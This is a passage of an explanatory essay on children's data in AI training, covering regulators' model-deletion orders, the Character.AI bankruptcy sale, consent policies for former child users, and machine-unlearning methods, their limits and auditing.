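Regulators can order a company to delete a model if the company broke the law to build it. Jones describes two such orders by the Federal Trade Commission. One, in 2022, required WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children, to destroy the data they had collected from children under 13 and any models or algorithms built with it. The other required the photo app company Everalbum to destroy models built on biometric data. The European Data Protection Board also lists deletion of a model as a possible remedy for unlawful use of data. These remedies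 apply only to unlawful training, so they would not help a former pupil whose parent gave valid consent and who now disagrees with it.

### The sale of Character.AI

A change of owner can also lead a company to treat children's data separately. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its platform and its users' chats. In November, 42 attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to follow the company's privacy policies or honour deletion requests. They argued that any sale must leave out children's chats.

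On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a newly formed buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. Adult users' accounts and chat histories will move to the new owner, but the accounts of under-18 users and "their associated data" will not. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

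The buyer also gets the AI models. Character.AI trained on its users' chats, so those models may have learned from conversations that the sale excludes. The attorneys general had asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data too, and Jones wants the sale paused until someone establishes how the company built the models. That might be feasible, because the states' filings say Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. The court could ask for those records before it approves the sale.

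The age limit may also fail to cover what young adults wrote as minors. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025, which means that many of the minors' chats are now more than a year old. The announcement refers to "under-18 users", which appears to mean people who are under 18 now. If so, when someone who confided in a chatbot at 16 in 2024 has since turned 18, those conversations will go to the new owner with the account. Character.AI could avoid this by asking these young adults before the transfer whether to include what they wrote as minors. This would be easy because they have accounts and can answer when they log in.

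### Four ways to handle 2035

The tutor company could adopt any of the four policies that biobanks use for people who joined as children. They would require different records and have different results:

| Policy | Who makes contact in 2035 | Records the company must have kept | The next model, if no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin opt-out | The former pupil | A link between the recordings and the old account | Uses the recordings |
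| Thick opt-out | The company | That link, a date of birth and a working address | Uses the recordings |
| Best-effort opt-in | The company | The same, plus a note of who said yes | Uses the recordings |
| Strict opt-in | The company | The link and a date of birth, and an address if it hopes for a yes | Leaves the recordings out |

Under thin opt-out, the former pupil would have to remember an app they used at nine, find out who owns it now and prove that an account in a parent's name contains their voice. Speaking wouldn't prove it, because an 18-year-old no longer sounds like the child on the recording. Thick opt-out and best-effort opt-in both depend on the company finding someone who probably had no email address in 2026. With best-effort opt-in, the company would at least know whose recordings it could use for a voice synthesiser.

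Strict opt-in is the only one of the four that still protects the child if the company has lost touch with the family. The software needs only a date next to each recording, and it deletes the recording if nobody has agreed by then. A new owner could run the same check without knowing anything about the family. Strict opt-in also gives the company a reason to keep addresses up to date, because the company otherwise loses the data.

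The company would lose a lot of data, though. If 1,000 former pupils behaved like the 28 young adults in the proton therapy registry, strict opt-in would leave it with recordings from about 214 of them, while thick opt-out would leave it with recordings from about 929. App users may behave differently, but the gap is still likely to be large.

None of the four policies would undo the 2027 and 2029 models, though a refusal would be a reason to test them for traces of the former pupil's data. Under strict opt-in, it would make sense to run that test for everyone who turns 18 that year, before the software deletes the recordings of those who haven't answered. A toymaker that built on the weights published in 2028 couldn't apply any of the policies, because it has none of the records in the table.

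### Leaving children's data out of training

A developer could avoid most of this by not training on children's data. The reading tutor's developer could still offer the app to everyone, and the app could still listen to children and correct them. COPPA lets a service use a recording of a child's voice without a parent's consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to respond to the child's request and deletes it immediately afterwards.

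A speech recogniser trained only on adults would probably make a bad reading tutor. Children have higher voices, pause in odd places and sound words out in pieces, and the tutor has to tell a misread word from one it has misheard. Children with a speech difficulty or an uncommon accent would get the worst corrections. Some other systems need data on children for safety. A car's vision system, for example, has to recognise a small child stepping off a pavement.

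The case for leaving children's data out of training is stronger for general-purpose image generators and chatbots. An image generator trained on few pictures of real children would be worse at drawing them, which is partly the aim, because people have misused realistic fakes. Filtering would be imperfect, since developers would have to estimate ages from faces or trust the birthdates users enter, but it would still exclude many pictures and conversations that developers now use without asking anyone.

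Developers whose products have to understand children could recruit and pay families, and record only what the model needs. Adults could also donate old recordings of themselves as children and consent to their use themselves, as long as nobody else is speaking on the tape. A dataset like this would be smaller and more expensive than recordings of everyone who uses the app. But if the tutor company had recruited 300 families in 2026, it would have only those 300 children to find when they grew up, and it could have arranged from the start how to reach them.

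## What it means to remove a person's data from a model

A company can delete a recording in seconds, but it is less clear what it would mean to delete that recording from a model already trained on it. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019), which gave one of the first formal answers, opens with an email from UK Biobank telling one of its authors that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted researchers to use their data. By then, researchers had trained thousands of models on the biobank's records.

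### A model that never saw the record

Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on the records of 10,000 patients, and one patient withdraws consent. The hospital should then end up with a model that looks as if it had learned only from the other 9,999, by Ginart and colleagues' standard. Researchers call the records to be removed the forget set and the remaining records the retain set. The ideal is the model they would get by training from scratch on the retain set.

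Even two training runs on the same data usually give different weights, because chance affects the starting weights and the order of the records. The standard therefore compares procedures. Removal has to produce every possible model with the same probability as retraining would:

$$R_A(D, A(D), i) =_d A(D_{-i})$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $A$ is the training procedure, $A(D)$ is the model it produced, $D_{-i}$ is the dataset without record $i$, and $R_A$ is the removal procedure. The sign $=_d$ means the two sides have the same probability distribution.

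This standard protects only people who withdraw their data. Ginart and colleagues point out that even a system that published its whole dataset could meet it by republishing the dataset without the withdrawn record. The basic version also assumes that people decide to withdraw without having looked at the model. That assumption fails when, for example, a woman withdraws because a chatbot recited her address, so Ginart and colleagues define a stricter version for requests that depend on what the model contains.

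### Removing records or removing a subject

Researchers use "machine unlearning" as a name for two different aims, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Untraining removes only the effect of having trained on specified records. Concept removal takes out everything a model has learned about a subject, from whatever records it came. (They reserve the word "unlearning" for concept removal.)

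Suppose a town councillor lets a chatbot company train a model on 30 of her blog posts. The company also trains it on the local newspaper, which reports on her votes. If she withdraws her consent, untraining is meant to produce the model the company would have had without the 30 posts, while concept removal is meant to produce the one it would have had without any data about her, including the newspaper reports.

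Her withdrawal calls for untraining, because the permission she gave, and can take back, was for her posts. The company never relied on her consent to use the newspaper, and it would be odd if withdrawing permission to use her blog made a chatbot forget her voting record. Triantafillou and colleagues also class requests to delete a user's data as untraining. Untraining is also more practical, because the forget set is a list of files that the company can look up, whereas nobody could reliably list every record that mentions her in a web-sized dataset.

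If she wants the chatbot to stop discussing her altogether, she needs a claim against the company's use of the newspaper reports, such as an objection under the GDPR. The company would have to weigh that claim separately.

For many private people, the two aims are nearly the same. Triantafillou and colleagues note that they coincide when the forget set contains every training record of the subject. The reading-tutor company probably has no recordings of the child's voice except those from the app, so untraining all of them would also remove whatever the model had learned about that voice.

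### When removal should change almost nothing

How much untraining should change a model depends on how much the record changed it. Researchers measure this with a memorisation score, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from Vitaly Feldman's work:

$$\text{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

For a speech recogniser, $x_i$ is an audio clip and $y_i$ is its correct transcript. The first term is the probability that a model $f$ transcribes the clip correctly when the clip was in its training data. The second is the same probability for models trained without it. Two invented clips from the reading tutor show the difference:

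| Clip | Probability with the clip | Probability without it | Score | What untraining should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child says an unusual surname | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Lower the probability to about 0.3 |
| The child reads "the dog ran home" | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.02 | Hardly anything |

Thousands of other children have read sentences like the second one, so the model would recognise it anyway. Unusual records tend to have higher scores. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a cat picture labelled "chair", which a model can learn from that picture but would never predict from other pictures.

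If every record in a forget set has a very low score and little effect on how the model handles other records, the right way to untrain the set is to leave the model unchanged. A company with good evidence of the scores would be right to respond to a withdrawal this way, though a parent might reasonably be suspicious. The company would still have to delete the files.

That evidence is hard to get because, to measure the second probability properly, the company would have to train several models without the clip, which is the expense it hoped to avoid. The score also leaves out only one record at a time. If the company has 200 clips of the child, each may score close to zero because the model learns nearly the same thing from the other 199, while removing all 200 might make a clear difference. The company should therefore estimate the combined effect of all the child's clips.

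Perfect untraining removes only the effect of the withdrawn records, so the model can still produce true statements about the person. After the company untrains the councillor's blog, the chatbot can still report how she voted, because it learned that from the newspaper. It might also guess correctly that she owns a dog, even if only the blog mentioned one, since many people do.

Removing a person's data can also leave a model that makes false statements. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, asked a language model for the date of an invented contract between two invented companies. The correct date was in 1998, but a model they had retrained without the contract confidently gave one in 2002. Someone who withdraws her data in the hope that a chatbot will say nothing about her may find that it makes something up instead. If removal is judged by whether the model behaves like one retrained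 without her data, this result still counts as successful.

### How close is close enough

Exact equality with retraining is a demanding standard, so researchers have relaxed it. *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) uses a measure of closeness from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much any one person's record can affect a published result. For a forget set $S$ and a removal procedure $U$, the definition requires two inequalities to hold for every set $R$ of possible models:

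$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

For any set of possible models, removing a person's data must produce a model in that set with nearly the same probability as retraining without the data. $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. If both are zero, removal is exact.

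With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, any outcome can be at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other, because $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that the company retrained the model without the child's recordings or removed them afterwards. Examining the weights could make the investigator at most about 52.5% sure of either. With $\varepsilon = 1$, an outcome can be up to about 2.7 times as likely under one procedure, and the investigator could become about 73% sure, so a company that promises "certified" removal should also publish its epsilon.

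The definition compares probabilities because weights can be very close to those of a model trained without the data and still reveal that the data was used. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a simple case, similar to a model with one weight for each word. If only the child's clip contains a certain surname, a model trained without the clip gives that surname a weight of exactly zero. If a removal method leaves the weight at 0.001, anyone who sees it knows that the surname was in the training data.

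A guarantee for one record also weakens when a person has many records. Differentially private training limits each record's effect from the start, so removing a single record later requires no extra work. But Triantafillou and colleagues note that the standard limit for $k$ records is $k\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each clip, the permitted ratio is 2.7 for ten clips and about 22,000 for a hundred, which is practically no guarantee. The company would need to set its limit for each child rather than for each clip.

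### Retraining from scratch

The most reliable way for the company to meet the standard is to apply it literally, by deleting the forget set and running the whole training procedure again on the remaining data. The guarantee is exact and easy to explain to a parent. But each withdrawal, or batch of withdrawals, requires another full training run.

Some simple models allow exact removal with much less computation. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, keeps its training records and compares each new case with the most similar ones, so deleting a stored record removes it from the model. Ginart and colleagues studied clustering, in which software sorts records into groups and describes each group by its average. They rounded the averages to a coarse grid. Removing one person from a large group usually doesn't change the rounded average, and their software could quickly check whether it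 had changed and retrain only if it had. This method and a second one, which split the data into parts, made deletion more than 100 times faster on average across six datasets. Developers of large neural networks have no such shortcut unless they set up the training for it beforehand.

### Certified removal for simple models

Guo and colleagues developed a method for linear models, which multiply each feature of a record by a weight and add up the results. In a trained model of this kind, the pulls of all the records on the weights balance out. When one record goes, the balance shifts, and the method calculates roughly where the new balance lies:

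$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1} \Delta$$

Here $w^*$ is the list of trained weights and $\Delta$ is the pull of the removed record. The Hessian, $H$, is a table of how sharply the loss on the remaining records curves as the weights change. This single step usually leaves a small error, and the direction of the error could reveal the removed record. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term to the loss when they first train the model, to hide such errors. Each removal uses up some of this protection, and when it runs out, the software retrains the model from scratch.

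The result is a mathematically proven $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee. In a test on handwritten digits, removal took 0.04 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for retraining. In another test, with $\varepsilon = 1$, a network trained on public images turned photographs of places into features, and a linear model used those features to classify the photographs. The linear model could support more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, but its accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for a version that supported no removals.

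Oddly shaped digits were the hardest to remove because they had affected the weights most. In the reading tutor, the equivalent would be recordings of children with unusual voices or names, who may also have the most reason to withdraw consent.

The method does not scale to large models, because the Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For a speech recogniser with 300 million weights, that is 90 quadrillion entries. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls such calculations intractable for large language models. The proof also requires a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have.

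Researchers have made some progress on both problems. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, describes certified methods for neural networks that approximate the Hessian or avoid it by fine-tuning with added noise. Many of these methods still assume that the loss changes smoothly, which may not be true of modern networks. Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, report that a recent method does not need that assumption, but that its noise can noticeably reduce a model's usefulness as the number of weights grows. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) still uses a linear model as the worked example that satisfies all the assumptions.

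The tutor company could get a certificate for part of its product. It could take a speech network trained on adults who had agreed to the use, leave it unchanged, and use the children's recordings only to train a linear layer that detects misread words. It would have to plan this in 2027, because Guo and colleagues' method generally adds its random term during training.

### Approximate removal for large models

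For large models, developers mostly use methods that adjust the existing weights for a short time and then test the result. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs the ordinary training step on the forget set with the sign reversed, so that the model gets worse at predicting those records:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \, \nabla L(w_t; S)$$

This doesn't undo the original training steps, since later steps built on them. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) tried it on language models that had memorised passages of their training data. They removed 32 passages at a time from a model with 2.7 billion weights. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token in these passages fell from 93.4% to 31.0%, while its average accuracy on nine standard tests fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. The smallest model they tried, with 125 million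 weights, lost most of its ability to hold a conversation.

They calculated that the method needed about 3.5 million times less computing than retraining the largest model. If retraining took 40 days, removal would take about a second on the same machines.

Jang and colleagues count a passage as forgotten when the model does no better on it than its average on text it has never seen. This test is reasonable for a leaked address, but it doesn't always match the result of retraining without the passage. A model trained without "the dog ran home" would still predict that sentence well, so reducing a model's performance on it to the average would remove more than the withdrawn clip had added.

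Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because the loss can rise without limit. Zhang and colleagues found that if it runs too long, the model soon produces gibberish, which they call "catastrophic collapse". Their alternative borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They treat each record in the forget set as a worse answer with no better one beside it, and minimise this loss:

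$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \, \mathbb{E}_S \left[ \log \left( 1 + \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{\beta} \right) \right]$$

The fraction compares how likely the current model and the original model are to produce the withdrawn text $y$ after the prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}_S$ is the average over the forget set and $\beta$ is a setting. The push on the weights fades as the model becomes less likely to produce the text. With $\beta = 1$, the push falls to about 2% of its initial strength once the text is a hundred times less likely than at the start. In tests with biographies of 200 invented authors, this method gave reasonable results even when it had to remove half of them, while earlier methods struggled to remove a tenth.

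The preference-based method takes longer than gradient ascent, though still little time compared with retraining. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026), gradient ascent took about 8 minutes for each target and the preference-based method about 15. In *ICU-Bench* (2026), a test with models that handle both images and text, each pass took 20 seconds with gradient ascent and 831 seconds with the preference-based method, but gradient ascent often severely damaged the model.

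Other methods edit a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for an input. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes one called representation misdirection. It trains the model so that the representations of inputs from the forget set point in a random direction, while those of inputs from the retain set stay nearly the same. The method takes little computation because it can stop at a middle layer. In *RA²* (2026), it took 103 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 194 for gradient ascent.

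Shen and colleagues steer the model toward a particular response instead of a random direction. They record its average internal state on questions it can't answer, such as ones about imaginary countries. They then retrain a single layer so that questions about the forget set produce that same state. When asked for the date of the invented contract, the edited model replied that the date could not be determined.

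The stated goal is to imitate a retrained model that admits it doesn't know, but in the example given, the retrained model made up a date. Many people would probably prefer the admission, but producing it is a different goal from untraining. It also carries a risk, because if a model declines to discuss one person but answers questions about the neighbours, the refusal may reveal that somebody asked for a removal.

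None of these approximate methods guarantees a result close to retraining. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* why no general guarantee is possible for methods that use only the forget set when training happens in stages. Two models can learn from the same datasets in a different order and have the same retrained model as their target. The paper proves for a simple linear case that gradient ascent drives the two models further apart, so it can't bring both to the target. Tests on language models with 1 to 14 billion weights showed the same divergence.

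A developer therefore has to rely on tests, and researchers don't agree on which ones to use. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a project to standardise them, compared eight methods on ten measures. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that approximate methods don't satisfy the legal right to erasure because they lack formal guarantees. That seems too strict for the GDPR, since the European Data Protection Board lets authorities take a company's own tests into account. But a company that relies on an approximate method should have to show its tests.

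### Output filters

An output filter checks what a model produces and blocks or changes some of it before the user sees it. The tutor company could add a rule that deletes the child's surname from every transcript. The rule would take an afternoon to add and very little computing to run on each transcript. The weights would not change, so under the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition the company would have removed nothing.

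A filter can only apply its rules. Jang and colleagues note that private information often has no fixed format and depends on context, so rules miss some of it. A filter that looks for the surname will not catch a misspelling, or a sentence that identifies the child by school and street. It can also block too much, for instance when another child with the same surname reads the name aloud. To block the name, the company has to keep it on a list, so the company still stores personal data about someone who asked it to stop.

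Some filters act on the model's probabilities instead of its finished text. Jang and colleagues tested one that mixes each next-token prediction with a uniform distribution over all tokens. It stopped the model from reproducing the memorised passages, but the largest model's average score on conversation tests fell from 11.5 to 6.9, compared with 11.1 after gradient ascent.

A filter is still useful while the company prepares a proper removal. If a parent reports that the tutor has written out their child's name and street, the company can block both on its own servers the same day, then retrain or edit the model.

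## Where machine unlearning falls short of honouring a withdrawal

Suppose the parent withdraws consent in 2030 and the reading-tutor company edits the 2027 model to remove the child's recordings, because retraining would cost too much. The parent would probably expect the recordings to be gone for good and want some way to check. They would also expect the removal to harm nobody else, to work whenever they decided to ask, and to reach every copy of the model. Research from 2025 and 2026 has found problems with meeting all of these expectations. Better methods could solve some, but others would remain even if the company retrained the model perfectly.

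### Removed data that comes back

To test whether a removal lasts, researchers train the edited model a little further and see whether it starts to reproduce the removed text again. They call this relearning. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tried it on a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, which had learned facts about invented authors. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the withdrawn text the model can reproduce:

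| How they removed the records | Right after removal | After more training on other records | After more training that included the withdrawn records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without them | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Representation misdirection | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |
| The preference-based method | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| Their own method, which sets selected weights to zero | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 |

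The middle column of scores is the most worrying because those scores recovered without the withdrawn records. An ordinary update might have the same effect. If the tutor company removed the child's recordings in 2030 and fine-tuned the model on recordings of new readers in 2031, some of what it had removed could return.

The retrained model barely changed, even when the further training included the withdrawn records. A short round of training was evidently not enough to teach those records to a model that had never seen them, so the edited models must have kept much of the information. Relearning is therefore a failure of current techniques and doesn't show that removal is impossible.

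Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, found the same weakness with real personal data. They tested 19 removal methods on personal details in emails from Enron, a collapsed American energy company. Most methods mainly changed the model's last layers and left the earlier ones almost unchanged, so fine-tuning could bring the details back. Even with the researchers' own two improved methods, fine-tuning recovered about 30% and 32% of the details.

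Some methods seem to resist relearning only because they have ruined the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports tests on eleven edited versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two versions whose general behaviour had survived regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the removed material. The versions that regained little had mostly stopped working properly.

People who think unlearning is good enough can point to the last row of the first table, where a more careful choice of weights made removal last longer. However, that model scored 0.49 for general usefulness, compared with 0.60 after retraining. They can also say that these tests exaggerate the danger because the researchers first fine-tuned the models on the records they later removed, whereas a recording that appears once in a huge dataset leaves much less to recover. That seems a fair reply for a company that keeps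 its weights private, provided it repeats its tests after every update.

A model can also retain information from a withdrawn record through copies of it. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which each target record had several near-copies, such as slightly altered pictures or reworded answers. When they removed only the target, traces of it usually remained, even in image models retrained from scratch. They consider this a failure of unlearning, which they think should remove a record's whole influence, including what it shares with similar records.

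That definition is too demanding when the similar records come from other people, whom the family's withdrawal doesn't cover. But the company must still find every clip and backup of the child's own recordings before it removes anything, and no editing method can find them.

### What two versions of a model reveal

Even perfect retraining can expose a withdrawn record to someone who still has the old model. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. An organisation publishes the exact sum of many people's numbers, Alice withdraws hers, and the organisation publishes the new sum. Anyone who saw both sums can subtract to get Alice's number, even though the new sum contains nothing from her.

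Comparing a language model with its retrained version can also reveal withdrawn data. Suppose a hospital's model learned from a patient's record and was then retrained without it, and somebody types her name followed by "diagnosed with" into both versions. The old model gives "asthma" a probability of 15% and "epilepsy" 12%. The retrained model still gives "asthma" 15%, but "epilepsy" only 1%. The old model alone would suggest asthma, but the comparison points to epilepsy because that prediction depended on her record.

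Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, measured how much this adds. They fine-tuned language models on a dataset, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of it, and tried to complete the missing records from their opening words or from details such as a patient's name. The table shows the share they recovered word for word:

| Withdrawn records | From the retrained model alone | From the old model alone | From both together |
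|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors, Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Invented patients' medical notes | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The withdrawal itself gave an attacker extra information about the people who withdrew. Combining many withdrawals into one retraining didn't help much, since the amount of data removed had little effect on the results. Adding unrelated data, up to ten times the amount removed, lowered the attack's success rate only slightly. Adding random noise during training worked better, but it erased most of the model's gains from fine-tuning.

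Edited models are far more exposed. *TRACE* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs removed text from two versions of a model without any prior knowledge of the text. The researchers used six common methods to edit Llama 2 7B to remove question-and-answer pairs about invented authors, eight at a time, and then recovered between 90% and 96% of the pairs exactly. They still recovered more than 70% when they removed 128 records at once. Compressing the edited model, as developers often do before release, made almost no difference in a similar test with news text. Exact retraining made the method much less successful, but a small fraction of the records remained recoverable.

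An outsider could have both versions if the company published the old weights. Someone without the weights might still have saved the word probabilities that some services return with each answer. In tests on a small model, *TRACE* recovered 28% to 58% of the records from such probabilities alone, compared with 51% to 84% with full access. The company may well have both versions too, because developers keep old ones for audits and in case an update goes wrong, and a thief or a dishonest employee could compare them.

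The best reply is that the retrained models revealed almost nothing on their own. If the tutor company has never published the 2027 weights and destroys them after retraining, an outsider has little to compare. Wu and colleagues also repeated only the fine-tuning, starting from the same pretrained model each time. Retraining everything from a new random start would also change many other predictions and would probably hide one person's record better. None of these experiments used speech recognisers, which may behave differently.

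If withdrawing a record changes a model's behaviour, someone who can compare the model before and after learns something about that record. Differentially private training can limit what they learn, but removing the record more thoroughly afterwards can't.

### Whether anyone can check

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven removal methods against four criteria. The model should no longer reproduce the withdrawn records, and it should still answer other questions well. An outsider shouldn't be able to tell from its answers that the company had removed something, but the company should be able to produce evidence of the removal. No method met all four criteria in the main comparison, which used data about invented authors. Only one preserved enough of the model's other knowledge, and outsiders could detect its removals.

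To produce the evidence, the company compares the original model with the edited one. The removal passes if the edited model assigns a much lower probability to the withdrawn records but not to the other records. Eight of the eleven methods passed this check, including representation misdirection, which did badly in the relearning tests above. Passing therefore shows that the company changed how the model treats the withdrawn records, but not that the records are gone. The parent also can't run the check independently, because it requires both models.

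Tiwary and colleagues propose a remedy for methods that fail the check. They first train the edited model further until each token of the withdrawn text is, on average, about 400 times less likely than under the original model. The original model then drafts an answer to each question, and software compares how likely the draft is under the two models. If the draft seems to contain withdrawn material, the software discards it and has the original model try again without the words in the rejected draft.

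With this remedy, the company still stores the model that learned from the withdrawn records and runs it for every answer. By the standard of retraining, it has deleted nothing, so the second step is an elaborate output filter. The filter improved most scores on the invented authors, but on news articles the score for other knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38. Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained the weights of either model might use the engineered gap to extract the data people had asked to have deleted. They say open models would need different safeguards.

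External tests can easily fail to detect a removal. In *PrivUn*, Chen and colleagues used a standard membership test, which is meant to detect whether a text was in the training data. It scored 0.436 before the removal and 0.424 afterwards, where guessing would score 0.5. A regulator relying on that test could not have told whether the company had removed anything.

A more promising approach is to prove how the company trained the new model. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which the company first publishes a commitment to its dataset and model, a record that hides their contents and that the company can't alter later. After a withdrawal, the company retrains without the withdrawn records and publishes a proof that it ran the agreed training steps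 on the remaining data. The parent can verify this proof without seeing any other child's recordings.

A company could still cheat by filling its training batches with clips whose effect on the weights closely resembles that of the withdrawn clip. It would get nearly the same model and could truthfully say that it left the clip out. Wang and colleagues propose selecting the batches with random numbers that the company can't manipulate and anyone can verify. Near-duplicates remain a problem because they have the same effect in any batch, so the company would also have to prove how similar each clip's effect is to that of the withdrawn one, which would expose suspicious clips.

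Such a proof concerns only the new model, so it doesn't show that the company has destroyed the old weights or the audio files. Wang and colleagues also accept that they can't stop a company from secretly passing on a dataset. The method requires retraining, so a company that edited its model to avoid that expense can't use it.

Someone also has to make companies do the work. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, point out that Everalbum and the facial recognition company Clearview AI kept personal data after people had asked them to delete it. A company has even more reason to cut corners with a trained model, because removal can make the model worse and customers can't see whether it happened. Lin and colleagues describe the loss with a formula:

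$$\text{loss in model quality} = \frac{G \eta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of the training data that people have withdrawn, $\varepsilon$ is the closeness limit in certified removal, and $G$ depends on the model. If withdrawals double from 1% to 2% of the data, the loss becomes four times as large. The company could cancel out this increase by quietly raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 2. An outcome could then be up to about 7.4 times as likely as under retraining, compared with about 1.6 times before.

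An auditor's tests give only a probability that a company has cheated. In the analysis, an auditor may need fewer inspections as withdrawals increase, because companies then remove data so much less thoroughly that the cheating is easier to detect. Announcing the level of inspection in advance is also more cost-effective than keeping it secret, and in the simulations it left both the auditor and the company better off. These results depend on certified removal, which works mainly for simple models, so they are a weak guide to auditing a large language model.

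Defenders of unlearning can reasonably say that regulators rarely get mathematical proof of anything, and that an inspector with access to the company's logs, code and test results could learn a lot. But examining a finished model's weights can't prove which records went into it, because different datasets can produce nearly identical models. Better techniques could reduce the resources needed to prove how the model was trained, but they can't remove this limit on what the weights can prove.

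### People who did not withdraw

One person's withdrawal can expose somebody else's data. Suppose five children score 62, 70, 75, 81 and 90 on a reading test, and their school publishes the median, 75. The family of the child who scored 90 then withdraws, and the school recalculates. It publishes the lower of the two middle scores, 70, which is the score of another child whose family did not withdraw. Cohen and colleagues use a median in this way to show that a person who withdraws can learn something she could not have learned by staying.

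An exact median always reveals somebody's value, so a leak from one may not be due to the withdrawal. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result about a task that an organisation can carry out once with strong privacy protection. They show that if the organisation honours withdrawals by perfect retraining, an attacker who controls a small number of records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by withdrawing them one at a time. The number of records the attacker needs grows with the dataset, but can grow arbitrarily slowly.

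The attack works because every withdrawal forces the organisation to publish a new set of approximate counts of the people in the dataset. Each set is too vague to identify anyone on its own. The number of the attacker's records that remain determines which counts the organisation publishes, so each withdrawal yields different counts of the same people. Enough of these counts together rule out every dataset except the real one and those very close to it.

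Cohen and colleagues designed this task for the proof, and it is nothing like training a speech recogniser. The result shows that the retraining standard permits such leaks, but not that every retrained model has them, and they say that some existing methods are safe in this respect. They propose also requiring that updates after withdrawals reveal nothing about the remaining people beyond what follows from the first release and the withdrawn records.

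A sum can meet that requirement. The organisation publishes a total with random noise added, and subtracts a person's exact number when she withdraws. The noise still protects everyone who stays, but anyone who compares the totals from before and after she withdraws learns her number. Cohen and colleagues think she should be free to accept that risk. This is reasonable if somebody explains the risk to her first, but a company that promises to "delete your data" is unlikely to do so.

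There is some evidence of a milder effect in ordinary models. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues removed the records most vulnerable to membership tests and found that other records then became more vulnerable. Something similar could happen with the tutor. If five children have read out the same rare surname and four of them withdraw, the model can learn the name only from the fifth. A company could check for this by repeating its memorisation tests on the families who remain as well as those who left.

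### Withdrawals that depend on what the model does

People's decisions to withdraw can depend on how the model behaves. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of Alice, who tries a new chatbot and sees no reason to object. After the company has updated it several times to remove other people's data, the chatbot begins to output her personal information, so she withdraws too. She can react because the company accepts requests at any time.

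In Bob's case, a company lets people try a model online and request removal before it publishes the weights. The model doesn't reveal anything about Bob, so he makes no request. But after the company processes everyone else's requests, the published version outputs his information. The reading-tutor company could easily have made this mistake in 2028 if it had offered families a preview. To avoid it, the company would have had to show them the version it intended to publish, and repeat the process if anyone withdrew.

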